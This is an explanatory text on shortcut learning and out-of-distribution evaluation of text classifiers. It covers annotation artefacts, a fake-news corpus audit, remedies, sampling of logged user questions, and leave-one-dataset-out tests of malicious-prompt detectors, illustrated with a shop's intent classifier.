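Much of the early evidence for shortcuts comes from SNLI and MNLI, two benchmarks that test whether a classifier can tell if one sentence follows from another. To build them, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right without seeing the sentences they were supposed to follow from. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

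Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artefacts" for the patterns behind this. Workers often wrote false sentences by adding a negation such as "nobody", and true ones by replacing a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The example true sentence in SNLI's instructions contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of a true sentence in the data.

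The best full model tested got 86.5% of SNLI right. It scored 93.4% on the pairs that the word-based classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap would exist without shortcuts, because the pairs that a classifier gets wrong probably include a higher proportion of unclear ones than the rest.

A crowd worker who writes a question for a given intent can fall into similar habits. Using other writers changes the habits but may not remove them. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset of the same kind, classifiers that were given only the second sentence did up to 14% worse on experts' pairs than on lay people's. However, they had trained only on lay people's pairs, so they had no chance to learn the experts' habits. Language models also repeat patterns in what they write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers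 trained on one model's second sentences did much better on other models' second sentences than on those in SNLI. If a developer has language models write both the training and the test questions, the test may therefore reward a classifier for learning patterns the models share.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) report in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that one person had written 24% of the questions in OpenBookQA, the science quiz, and that BERT could recognise that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. They then compared a random split with one in which five people wrote all the test questions and none of the training questions. They did this for five different groups of writers, and each time accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than with the random split.

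Accuracy might have dropped because the new writers' questions were harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues took each of the most productive writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of that writer's test questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, another quiz, so much of the drop came from unfamiliarity with the writer. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples. A shop with ten question writers is closer to OpenBookQA, and none of its customers wrote training questions.

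A cue in the data does no harm unless the classifier uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether classifiers rely on ten patterns in MNLI that predict a label, including negation and high word overlap. They had a language model edit each pattern out of a sample of sentence pairs without changing the correct answer, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on it. Suspicious words found in the training data therefore still need to be tested on the classifier.

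### An audit of a fake-news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular corpus of genuine and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. All 21,417 genuine articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the publisher, without assessing whether the article is true.

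Verma trained logistic regression on less and less of the content:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Topic field only, no text | 1.000 |
| Headline and text as supplied | 0.994 |
| The same, without duplicates and the word "Reuters" | 0.981 |
| Cleaned text, trained on only 543 articles | 0.933 |
| Cleaned text, headline only | 0.927 |
| Cleaned text, without the 1,000 words with the largest weights | 0.926 |

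The topic field gives a perfect score because genuine and fake articles have no topic labels in common. "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles, and 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training data, but removing both the word and the duplicates lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. The words with the largest weights include "said", "video", "featured" and the names of weekdays, which reflect how a news agency and a website present their articles. With a thousand of these words deleted, F1 was still 0.926, so the shortcut is a whole style of writing that can't be removed with a word list.

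The 543-article result is weaker evidence than the others, because a classifier can also learn an easy task from a few hundred examples without relying on a shortcut.

Verma then split the corpus differently. In the topic-disjoint split, the training articles covered mostly US politics and the test articles had other topic labels, such as world news for the genuine articles. In the temporal split, the test set contained the most recent articles. Both splits also lowered the share of fake articles in the test set from 46% to about 12%. The table shows the results for the best linear classifier and for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. "F1 at 46% fake" is the score after Verma left out enough genuine articles to restore the original balance.

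| Classifier and split | F1 | F1 with the best threshold | F1 at 46% fake | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Linear, temporal | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Linear, topic-disjoint | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| DistilBERT, random | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DistilBERT, topic-disjoint | 0.259 | 0.802 | 0.689 | 0.871 | 0.965 |

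The linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points on new topics. Restoring the class balance left a fall of only 4.8 points, and Verma concludes that most of the loss came from the class balance and a threshold that no longer suited it. That conclusion depends on which change one makes first. On the random split, the classifier wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 genuine articles, or 0.6%. On new topics, its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5%. Applying the first rate and the old recall to a test set with 12% fake articles gives the missing cell in this table of F1 scores:

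| | 46% fake | 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 0.991 | 0.973 (calculated) |
| New topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The change in class balance lowers F1 by less than 2 points on familiar topics and by almost 14 on new ones. The calculated value closely matches the result on the temporal split, where F1 is 0.977 at nearly the same balance. Most of the drop therefore comes from the combination of new topics and the change in class balance. A ninefold rise in false alarms lowers F1 only slightly when fake and genuine articles are about equally common, but lowers it a lot when there are seven genuine articles for every fake one.

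Verma measures the loss of ranking ability by average precision, which is calculated by sorting the articles by score, working out the precision of the list down to each fake article, and averaging these values. It fell by 5.2 points. Verma treats this figure as unaffected by the class balance, but average precision depends on the class balance because precision does. AUC, which doesn't, fell by only 1.2 points. The classifier still ranked articles less well on new topics, where it put about 1 in 80 pairs of a fake and a genuine article in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 2,000 on the random split.

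DistilBERT was better than the linear classifier on the random split but far worse on new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Its F1 on the validation set, which came from the training topics, was 0.9995, so the usual check before release did not reveal the problem. The result was similar with five random seeds. Verma concludes that a more powerful model fits the shortcut more closely. But only DistilBERT's input kept punctuation and digits. Verma regards this as an advantage for DistilBERT, yet punctuation is part of a publisher's style and may have strengthened the shortcut.

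In a final test, all the models classified 1,267 short political statements from LIAR, a separate fact-checking benchmark. The models' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the articles average 415, so the change of format may explain part of this failure.

A seven-word question shows much less of its writer's style than a news article does, and most intent benchmarks collect the questions for all intents in the same way. Shortcuts as strong as those in the fake-news corpus are therefore likely only where each class comes from its own source. This is the case in GQR-Bench, which uses abusive posts as out-of-scope texts. Similarly, a classifier of malicious prompts can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from.

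Verma's methods are useful for questions too. The shop could train a classifier on only the name of the employee who wrote each question. If the name predicts the intent well, the employee's writing style may too. The temporal result also applies here. Testing on next month's questions from the same employees would not show that the classifier relies on their habits, but testing on a new employee's questions might.

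### Misleading words in people's own questions

The training data for one task in MEDIQA 2019, a medical competition, rewarded simple word overlap. The task paired a health question from a member of the public with a frequently asked question. Systems had to decide whether every answer to the second would also at least partly answer the first. Bannihatti Kumar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Dr.Quad at MEDIQA 2019*, found that matching pairs in the training data always shared many words. In 1,543 of the 8,588 training pairs, the two questions were identical. The questions in non-matching pairs were unrelated, such as one about whether two drugs interact and one about injecting a tendon.

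A classifier that counts shared words would do very well on such data. In the 302 validation pairs, however, the public's questions were longer, with irregular spelling, punctuation and capitals, and non-matching pairs shared words too. For example, one person's question about recent therapies for arrhythmia was paired with a question about what arrhythmia is.

With the original training data, the team's model had an F1 of 77.4 on the validation pairs and 58.9 on the 230 test pairs. The team then trained it on the validation pairs instead, plus copies in which standard medical names replaced the original terms. F1 on the test pairs rose to 61.5, and to 64.9 when the terms in the test questions were replaced too. With so few test pairs, the gain of 2.6 points could be chance, but about 300 suitable pairs and their altered copies still did at least as well as the 8,588 unsuitable pairs in the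 original training data.

Training on the wrong kind of pairs can't be the whole explanation for the low test score, because the same model did much better on the validation pairs, which also differed from the training data. The errors also point to word overlap, which most of the team's models relied on strongly. In one test pair, someone wanted a cure for adenomyosis, a disease of the womb, and hoped to see a specialist. This was wrongly predicted to match a question about whether one needs to see a doctor for adenomyosis.

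The second case, topic classification, is closer to the shop's task. *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (Medhat, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions that students had asked an AI teaching assistant in a graduate course into 42 course topics and an "unknown" class. The classifier labelled 56 of 70 hand-labelled questions correctly (80%, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points). It was less accurate on course topics alone, because the 80% includes 22 off-topic questions, which it recognised well.

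Medhat and colleagues attribute 7 of the 14 errors to a misleading keyword. For example, the classifier assigned a question about AI researcher Schank's primitive actions to the topic "Classification" instead of "Commonsense Reasoning". In another five errors, it confused neighbouring topics that share vocabulary. The last two involved vague questions or a wrong use of "unknown".

The keyword errors resemble those of the HINT3 platforms, which assigned a question about a discount to the intent for monthly instalments because it contained "emi". But the students' classifier had trained on questions from the same course, so its errors can't come from a difference between benchmark and users. Half of the topics had five training questions or fewer, and with so few examples the classifier can give any distinctive word too much weight. Medhat and colleagues expect more training data to fix this,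 which it would if the new questions included the misleading words in other topics. But in the COD example, ten times as many questions of the same kind would leave the probability of payment at 0.89.

The number of influential words may be small. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) reports that MIT researchers found that in some applications 0.1% of a 30,000-word vocabulary, about 30 words, accounted for almost half of the cases in which a small edit changed a classifier's answer. The researchers were searching for edits that would fool the classifier, so this is weak evidence of how often users' wording does so.

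### Remedies

The simplest idea is to delete the examples that contain the cue, but this can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all false sentences containing "no" from SNLI leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a sign of those. They suggest balancing the cue across the labels instead. For the shop, that would mean adding delivery questions that mention COD.

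If new questions are too expensive, a developer can rebalance the existing data. Classifiers trained on CivilComments, a set of public comments labelled as toxic or not, tend to treat mentions of some groups of people as a sign of toxicity. To counter this, Ravuru and Srivastava drew equal numbers of comments with and without each suspicious pattern for each label, and retrained only BERT's last layer on them. When comments were grouped by label and identity mentioned, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

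The same method failed on sentence pairs. The best method tested on that task trained a second, deliberately simple model on the suspicious patterns alone, then combined it with the main model so that the main model would rely less on those patterns. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test on which word overlap is misleading, but the method was among the weaker ones on CivilComments. A developer can't know in advance which remedy will suit a new task, and needs test data without the shortcut to find out.

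It is also possible to leave the classifier alone and change its input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the cue in each question, run the model on every version and average the results. They prove that if the cue and the rest of the text are independent for a given label, an ideal classifier adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the positive label for each value s of the cue:

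λ(s) = ln( P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) )

Suppose "please" occurs in 90% of the shop's cancellation questions and 10% of the others. Its presence then multiplies the odds of cancellation by 9, and its absence divides them by 9. Take a parcel question whose other words give cancellation a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. With "please", the probability rises to 0.69 and the classifier gets the question wrong. Without it, the probability falls to 0.03. The average of these two probabilities is 0.36, which is below one half, so averaging gives the right answer, although the correct probability is 0.2. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed averages of this kind rank the questions correctly but generally give inaccurate probabilities.

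One test of this method used short biographies of attorneys and paralegals. Gender agreed with occupation 95% of the time in the training data, and the relationship was reversed in the test data. The method raised the average AUC of the fine-tuned models from 0.27 to 0.93, almost the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. A shop would face a much milder change than this complete reversal. The developer also has to know the shortcut and be able to remove it without changing the meaning. That works for "please" but not for "COD", which is sometimes what the customer is asking about.

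### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A remedy that works without knowing what the shortcut is would be more useful. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) proposes replacing the usual classifier, which estimates P(y|x) directly, with a generative one, which models how likely the text is for each label, P(x|y). It picks the label with the highest P(x|y) · P(y). Once a single cue is enough for the usual classifier to answer a training question confidently and correctly, it learns little more from that question. A generative classifier has to predict every word, so it keeps learning from the rest of the question.

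Their evidence for text is one dataset, CivilComments; the other four main benchmarks are images. The generative classifier got 61.4% right on the worst-served group, against 53.3% for a standard classifier, but only 79.8% right on ordinary test comments, against 90.6%. When they trained the same network both ways, it scored 61.4% on the worst-served group as a generative classifier and 35.7% as a standard one, which is good evidence that the training objective matters. But they trained all these text models from scratch. The pretrained BERT with Ravuru and Srivastava's rebalanced last layer did better on both measures, with 71.8% for the worst group and 91.0% on average.

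Generative classifiers don't always avoid shortcuts. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest, makes the same mistake about the late COD order. It compares how often each word occurs in each intent, usually after adding 1 to every count to avoid zeros. "COD" then favours payment by 81 to 1, and "late" favours delivery by 11 to 1. Together they favour payment by 81 to 11, which gives payment a probability of 0.88.

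Li and colleagues say that neither generative nor discriminative classifiers are always better. In their simulations, the generative method ignored the shortcut when the genuine cue was very consistent, but did worse than logistic regression when that cue was noisier. Their generative text classifier also has to process each question once per label, or 77 times for the intents in BANKING77.

### A shortcut for one group of users

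All these remedies face the objection that a cue is a shortcut only relative to some population of users. If 95% of the messages that mention COD at one shop are about payment, the cue is useful there, and removing it would lower accuracy. At another shop, where half of those messages are about late parcels, giving the cue the same weight would cause many errors. Matton and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it covers correlations that "may not hold at test time".

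Even a cue that is part of what the label means may not be safe for every population. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns of sentiment words in film reviews and found that removing them while preserving the sentiment left BERT's predictions almost unchanged. They argue that such words are what the task measures. But "COD" is also part of what a payment question is about, and it still misleads the classifier when a customer mentions it in passing.

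A shortcut can fail even when the labels keep the same meaning. "My COD order is late" is a delivery question at both shops, so P(y|x), the probability of each label given the whole question, is the same. But P(y|cue), the probability of each label given only that the message contains "COD", differs because customers at the second shop send more messages like this one. The shop can't estimate P(y|cue) for its users from the benchmark, but it can do so by labelling a sample of the logged messages that contain each heavily weighted word.

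## How out-of-distribution accuracy is measured

Labelling logged messages also lets the shop measure the share of customers' questions its classifier gets right, which is what it most wants to know. The other methods are substitutes that need fewer labelled user questions, or none, but each depends on an assumption that the shop can check only with labelled user questions.

### Sampling and labelling user questions

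Suppose the shop's chatbot received 10,000 opening messages last month. The shop draws 500 of them at random, and its staff label each one with an intent or as out of scope. They find 400 in-scope questions, and the classifier got 312 of these right. Its OOD accuracy is therefore 78%, with a 95% interval of

0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/400) = 0.78 ± 0.04

The transfer gap is 96 − 78 = 18 points. Chance affects both accuracies, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0062² + 0.0207²) = 0.0216, which again gives an interval of about ±4 points. Halving the interval around the 78% to ±2 points would take four times as many labels, or about 1,650 in-scope questions.

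The classifier also rejected 40 of the 100 out-of-scope messages, so it handled 352 of the 500 messages correctly, or 70.4%. The shop should keep all three figures, because better training questions may raise the 78% without changing the 40%.

The interval is valid only if every message had the same chance of selection. The first 500 messages in the log would cover only about a day and a half, perhaps just after a sale. Leaving out messages that are very short or hard to read would turn the sample into another curated benchmark. Exact repeats should also stay in. If 300 customers typed "where is my order", that question should have 300 chances of selection, even if it also occurs in the training data, because customers will keep asking it.

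Staff should label the messages without seeing the classifier's predictions, since people may accept a plausible suggestion when a question is ambiguous. In the earlier example of ambiguous questions, the best possible classifier matched 92% of the staff's labels. If the staff saw its predictions and accepted any that seemed reasonable, the same classifier would score 100%.

A labelled sample also loses its value as a test once the shop has used it to move a threshold or choose between two models. The simplest solution is to split the sample at the start, use one half for these decisions and keep the other half for the final test.

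### Rare classes

A random sample contains few examples of a rare class. If the classifier assigns 5% of messages to the cancellation class, a sample of 400 includes about 20 of them. At a precision of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±21 points.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the log into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number of messages from each. Here the shop divides its log by the classifier's own answer and labels 200 messages from each part:

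| Classifier's answer | Messages in the log | Labelled | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 500 | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Anything else, including rejection | 9,500 | 200 | 142 (71%) |

The precision for cancellations is now 60% ± 7 points. To get the accuracy on the whole log, the shop weights each stratum's accuracy by the stratum's share of the log:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 71% = 70.4%

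Without the weights, the result would be 262 out of 400, or 65.5%, because supposed cancellations make up ten times as large a share of the sample as of the log. The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but the shop knows the weights exactly. The weighted overall figure has a wider interval, ±6 points compared with ±4.5 for a simple random sample of 400.

Recall is harder to measure, because the missed cancellations are spread among the other 9,500 messages. Suppose 4 of the 200 messages labelled from them are cancellations. That rate of 2% suggests the log contains 190 missed cancellations. The classifier found about 300 (60% of 500), so its recall is 300/490, or 61%. But with only four cases, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%, and recall from 38% to 85%.

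It would help to add a third stratum, which the shop would sample heavily, for messages that the classifier assigned to another category but gave a cancellation score above, say, 0.05. The shop would still have to sample the remaining messages, because some customers ask to cancel in words that the classifier scores below that threshold.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A developer without logs of real user questions can at least test on a dataset from another source. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer gathers several datasets for the same task, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

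*When Benchmarks Lie* applies this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The main classifier is a logistic regression whose inputs are a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model just after it reads the prompt.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. This means that the classifier ranked 1 in 250 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order in cross-validation, and about 1 in 11 on left-out datasets. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

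On the six datasets that came with an official test set, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier was trained without the rest of that dataset. One of the six consists of ordinary business emails from the company Enron, all harmless. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. On two other collections of harmless prompts, it wrongly flagged only 0.4% and 2.0%, even though it had never seen prompts from them. A developer who had left out only one of these three collections could have reached very different estimates of the false-alarm rate, depending on which one it was.

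The gaps for the six datasets are approximate because the two accuracies in each pair come from different prompts. The first is measured on the official test set and the second on a separate pool of at most about 10,000 prompts, so part of a gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. One official test set has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy of 80.2% has a margin of error of ±7 points, and its gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance. It would be cleaner to train one classifier with the dataset and one without it, then test both on the same prompts.

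The composition of the datasets is a larger problem. After the researchers merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from these 11 correctly by detecting which dataset they came from, which raises the cross-validation score. This doesn't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes, though one of those five is 91% malicious.

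AUC cannot be computed for a dataset with a single class, so the study pools the scores for all left-out datasets. These scores come from 17 different classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may correspond to 0.7 from another. Some of the wrongly ordered pairs may be due to these differences in scale, in which case the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 overstates how much worse each classifier ranks prompts.

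The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the main classifier's inputs and 96.6% of the time with a different set of inputs derived from the same language model. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart, but this doesn't prove that the main classifier relies on the differences. The researchers identified 14 input features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, and removing these features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. The researchers do not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

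Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the classifier so that a second one could not tell the datasets apart. The best, which the researchers tried on a different language model, improved the overall result by 0.7 points. The worst, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered the result by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset also carry some information about whether a prompt is malicious. That would make it hard to remove the information about the dataset without losing some of the information about malicious prompts.

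Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates a classifier's accuracy on another published dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* acknowledges that this estimate is too high for real use if the datasets were collected the same way, and could be too high or too low if none of them resembles real traffic. Duplicate prompts in the study can also make the estimate too high, because leaving out one dataset did not remove every copy of its prompts from the training data.

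The shop can use the method on a smaller scale if its questions come from several sources, such as employees, crowd workers and old emails. Leaving each source out of training in turn would show how much the classifier depends on having seen that kind of writing.

### Is a second dataset a good stand-in for users?

Many studies test a classifier on a single additional dataset and treat the result as a measure of how well it generalises. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such dataset predicts success on another. They trained language models on 128 sentence pairs from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two large models trained on SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

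| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, but a researcher who tested it only on MNLI would conclude that it generalises well. Which model looks better also depends on the test set, since OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS.

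Two test sets can agree simply because better models do better on both. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on each OOD test set from in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted accuracy:

e = OOD accuracy − f(in-distribution accuracy)

They then calculated the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one test set, it tends to do so on the other. The correlations had no consistent sign. The same pair of test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The study covers only this task, and models trained on so few examples may be less stable than most classifiers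 in use.

The second dataset can consist of real questions. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that find the answer to a question in a given text. All the models were trained on SQuAD, whose questions crowd workers wrote after reading a passage. The study also included Natural Questions, a dataset built from real search queries.

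Štefánik and colleagues studied five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it can answer and those it can't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by how much lower its accuracy was on the second group. They then ranked the models by reliance and compared this with the models' ranking by accuracy on each dataset.

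Kendall's correlation, τ, measures how well the two rankings of the models agree. Without ties, τ is the share of all model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The share in the same order is therefore (1 + τ)/2.

| Dataset used to rank the models by accuracy | Kendall's τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
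| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD validation (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 55% |

Accuracy on Natural Questions was thus little better than chance for identifying which of two models relied less on shortcuts, and accuracy on ordinary validation data was much better. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the texts is the cause. Natural Questions texts contain reference marks and SearchQA texts contain markers between sections, so a model's score may depend largely on how well it handles these.

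But this result doesn't show that real queries are a bad test of accuracy for users. The shortcut ranking comes from SQuAD's validation questions, so accuracy on those questions has an advantage in the comparison. A model can also rely little on these five shortcuts and still fail on real queries for other reasons, such as missing context. If so, a test on real queries should rank models differently.

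A second dataset may contain the same shortcuts as the first. When Štefánik and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA instead of SQuAD, the average relative drop in accuracy without shortcuts rose from about 3% to 15%. A model that has learned a shortcut may score well on any dataset where the shortcut works, even if the model's users ask different questions.

### Accuracy on a line

In image classification, a model's benchmark accuracy can closely predict its accuracy on other test sets, whereas the evidence so far suggests that it is a poor predictor. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on a different test set. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line was well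 below the diagonal, so all the models were less accurate on the different test set, but by a predictable amount.

The line is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform. It replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 96% becomes 1.75. The relationship is then

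Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

With the invented values a = 1 and b = −1, a classifier that scores 90% on the benchmark would classify 61% of user questions correctly. One that scores 96% would classify 77% correctly, and one that scores 98% would classify 85% correctly, so a two-point difference on the benchmark would correspond to an eight-point difference on user questions.

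A line relating models' accuracy on data like their training data to their accuracy on out-of-distribution data had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.997 for a remake of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Training on more data from the same source moved models along this line but not away from it.

Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line arises in a simple case. Suppose each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α, their spread is multiplied by γ, and the clouds move together in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the transformed accuracies are then very nearly proportional, with slope α/γ. If the clouds are 30% closer together and their spread is unchanged,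 96% accuracy on the original data becomes 89% on the new data. The proof fails if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. This suggests one reason why shortcuts could break the pattern, since the classifier then relies on exactly the features that change.

Developers can use the line to check whether a new training method improves transfer or only raises accuracy in general. They calculate a model's effective robustness, which is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. The shop's classifier scores 96% on the benchmark and 78% on user questions. The line predicts 77% on user questions, so its effective robustness is 1 point. A second classifier that scores 94% and 78% would have an effective robustness of 7 points, because the line predicts 71%. Both classifiers are equally useful to customers today, but the second one's training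 method may be the better one to develop further.

One experiment also helps explain why the line lies below the diagonal. Miller and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its remake without training them on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies fell on a different line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Training on a benchmark therefore seems to cause part of the gap, and the rest arises because the remake is harder for current models.

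None of these experiments used text, though Miller and colleagues cite similar results from language processing. The pattern failed for some kinds of image. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Fitting a line also requires labelled OOD data. The shop can use the line to compare new classifiers once it has tested several on users' questions, but it can't use it to predict how large the first gap will be.

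### When the benchmark score rises and accuracy elsewhere falls

Sometimes a classifier with a higher benchmark score is less accurate on real questions. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its classifier. One ignores the word "please" and scores 94% on the benchmark and 82% on customers' questions. The other treats "please" as a sign of cancellation and scores 96% on the benchmark and 78% on customers' questions. If the shop chose by benchmark score, it would pick the version that works less well for customers.

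Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. Starting with Camelyon17, they took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each many times. Some runs used a method that pushes the copies to rely on different features. Among the copies of a single network, accuracy on the new hospital rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

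Teney and colleagues found similar patterns, to different extents, in four of five other datasets, including both text datasets. One of the text datasets contains abstracts of scientific papers in 172 categories, with training and OOD test data from different periods. They trained a very small version of BERT on it with several methods and ten random seeds, and tested the model after every pass through the training data. The version with the highest in-distribution accuracy usually did not have the highest accuracy on the OOD data.

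The second text dataset was CivilComments, where out-of-distribution accuracy was the accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at different points when the whole network was trained, but there was almost no conflict between them when only the last layer was trained.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed these cases because of how they selected models. If researchers train every model for a fixed time, or keep only those with the best in-distribution score, the resulting models have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, so the reversal can't appear in the plot. When Teney and colleagues selected their own Camelyon17 models this way, the pattern disappeared.

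They suggest that the size of the shift determines the pattern. If the new data differ little, most cues still work and the points lie on a rising line. With a larger shift, more of the cues are misleading, so models with the same benchmark score can get very different results on the new data, and higher benchmark scores can even go with worse results. If the shift is extreme, every model fails. They call this ordering informal, and they can't say how common reversals are. Their text experiments used a much smaller network than most current classifiers.

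The safest response is for the shop to use labelled user questions to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. It should take these questions from the half of the sample it set aside for such decisions.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Labelling questions takes time, so developers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. One way is to average its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. This average equals the accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, and likewise for every other value. For example, if a calibrated classifier has confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on four questions, the average is 0.75, so the expected number of correct answers is three.

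Calibration on the benchmark may not carry over to user questions. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa to tell human writing from machine-generated text on nine of the ten subject areas in a large dataset and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each area. Half of the 10,000 test texts were human-written. The detector gave 99.4% of all the texts a probability of machine writing below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of these near-certain predictions were correct. A developer without labels would have estimated from these probabilities that accuracy was more than 94%.

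Almost all of the detector's confident errors were human texts classified as machine-generated. It gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-generated. Its average AUC was still 0.934, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Shen and colleagues therefore also measured recall at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts, and it averaged 58.8%. The two measures can rank detectors differently. On a collection of academic texts, a detector trained on one benchmark had an AUC of 0.920 and a recall of 4.2% at this threshold, while a detector trained on another had an AUC of 0.785 and a recall of 34.0%. Setting such a threshold requires labelled human texts from the new source, so a developer who has none can't set it.

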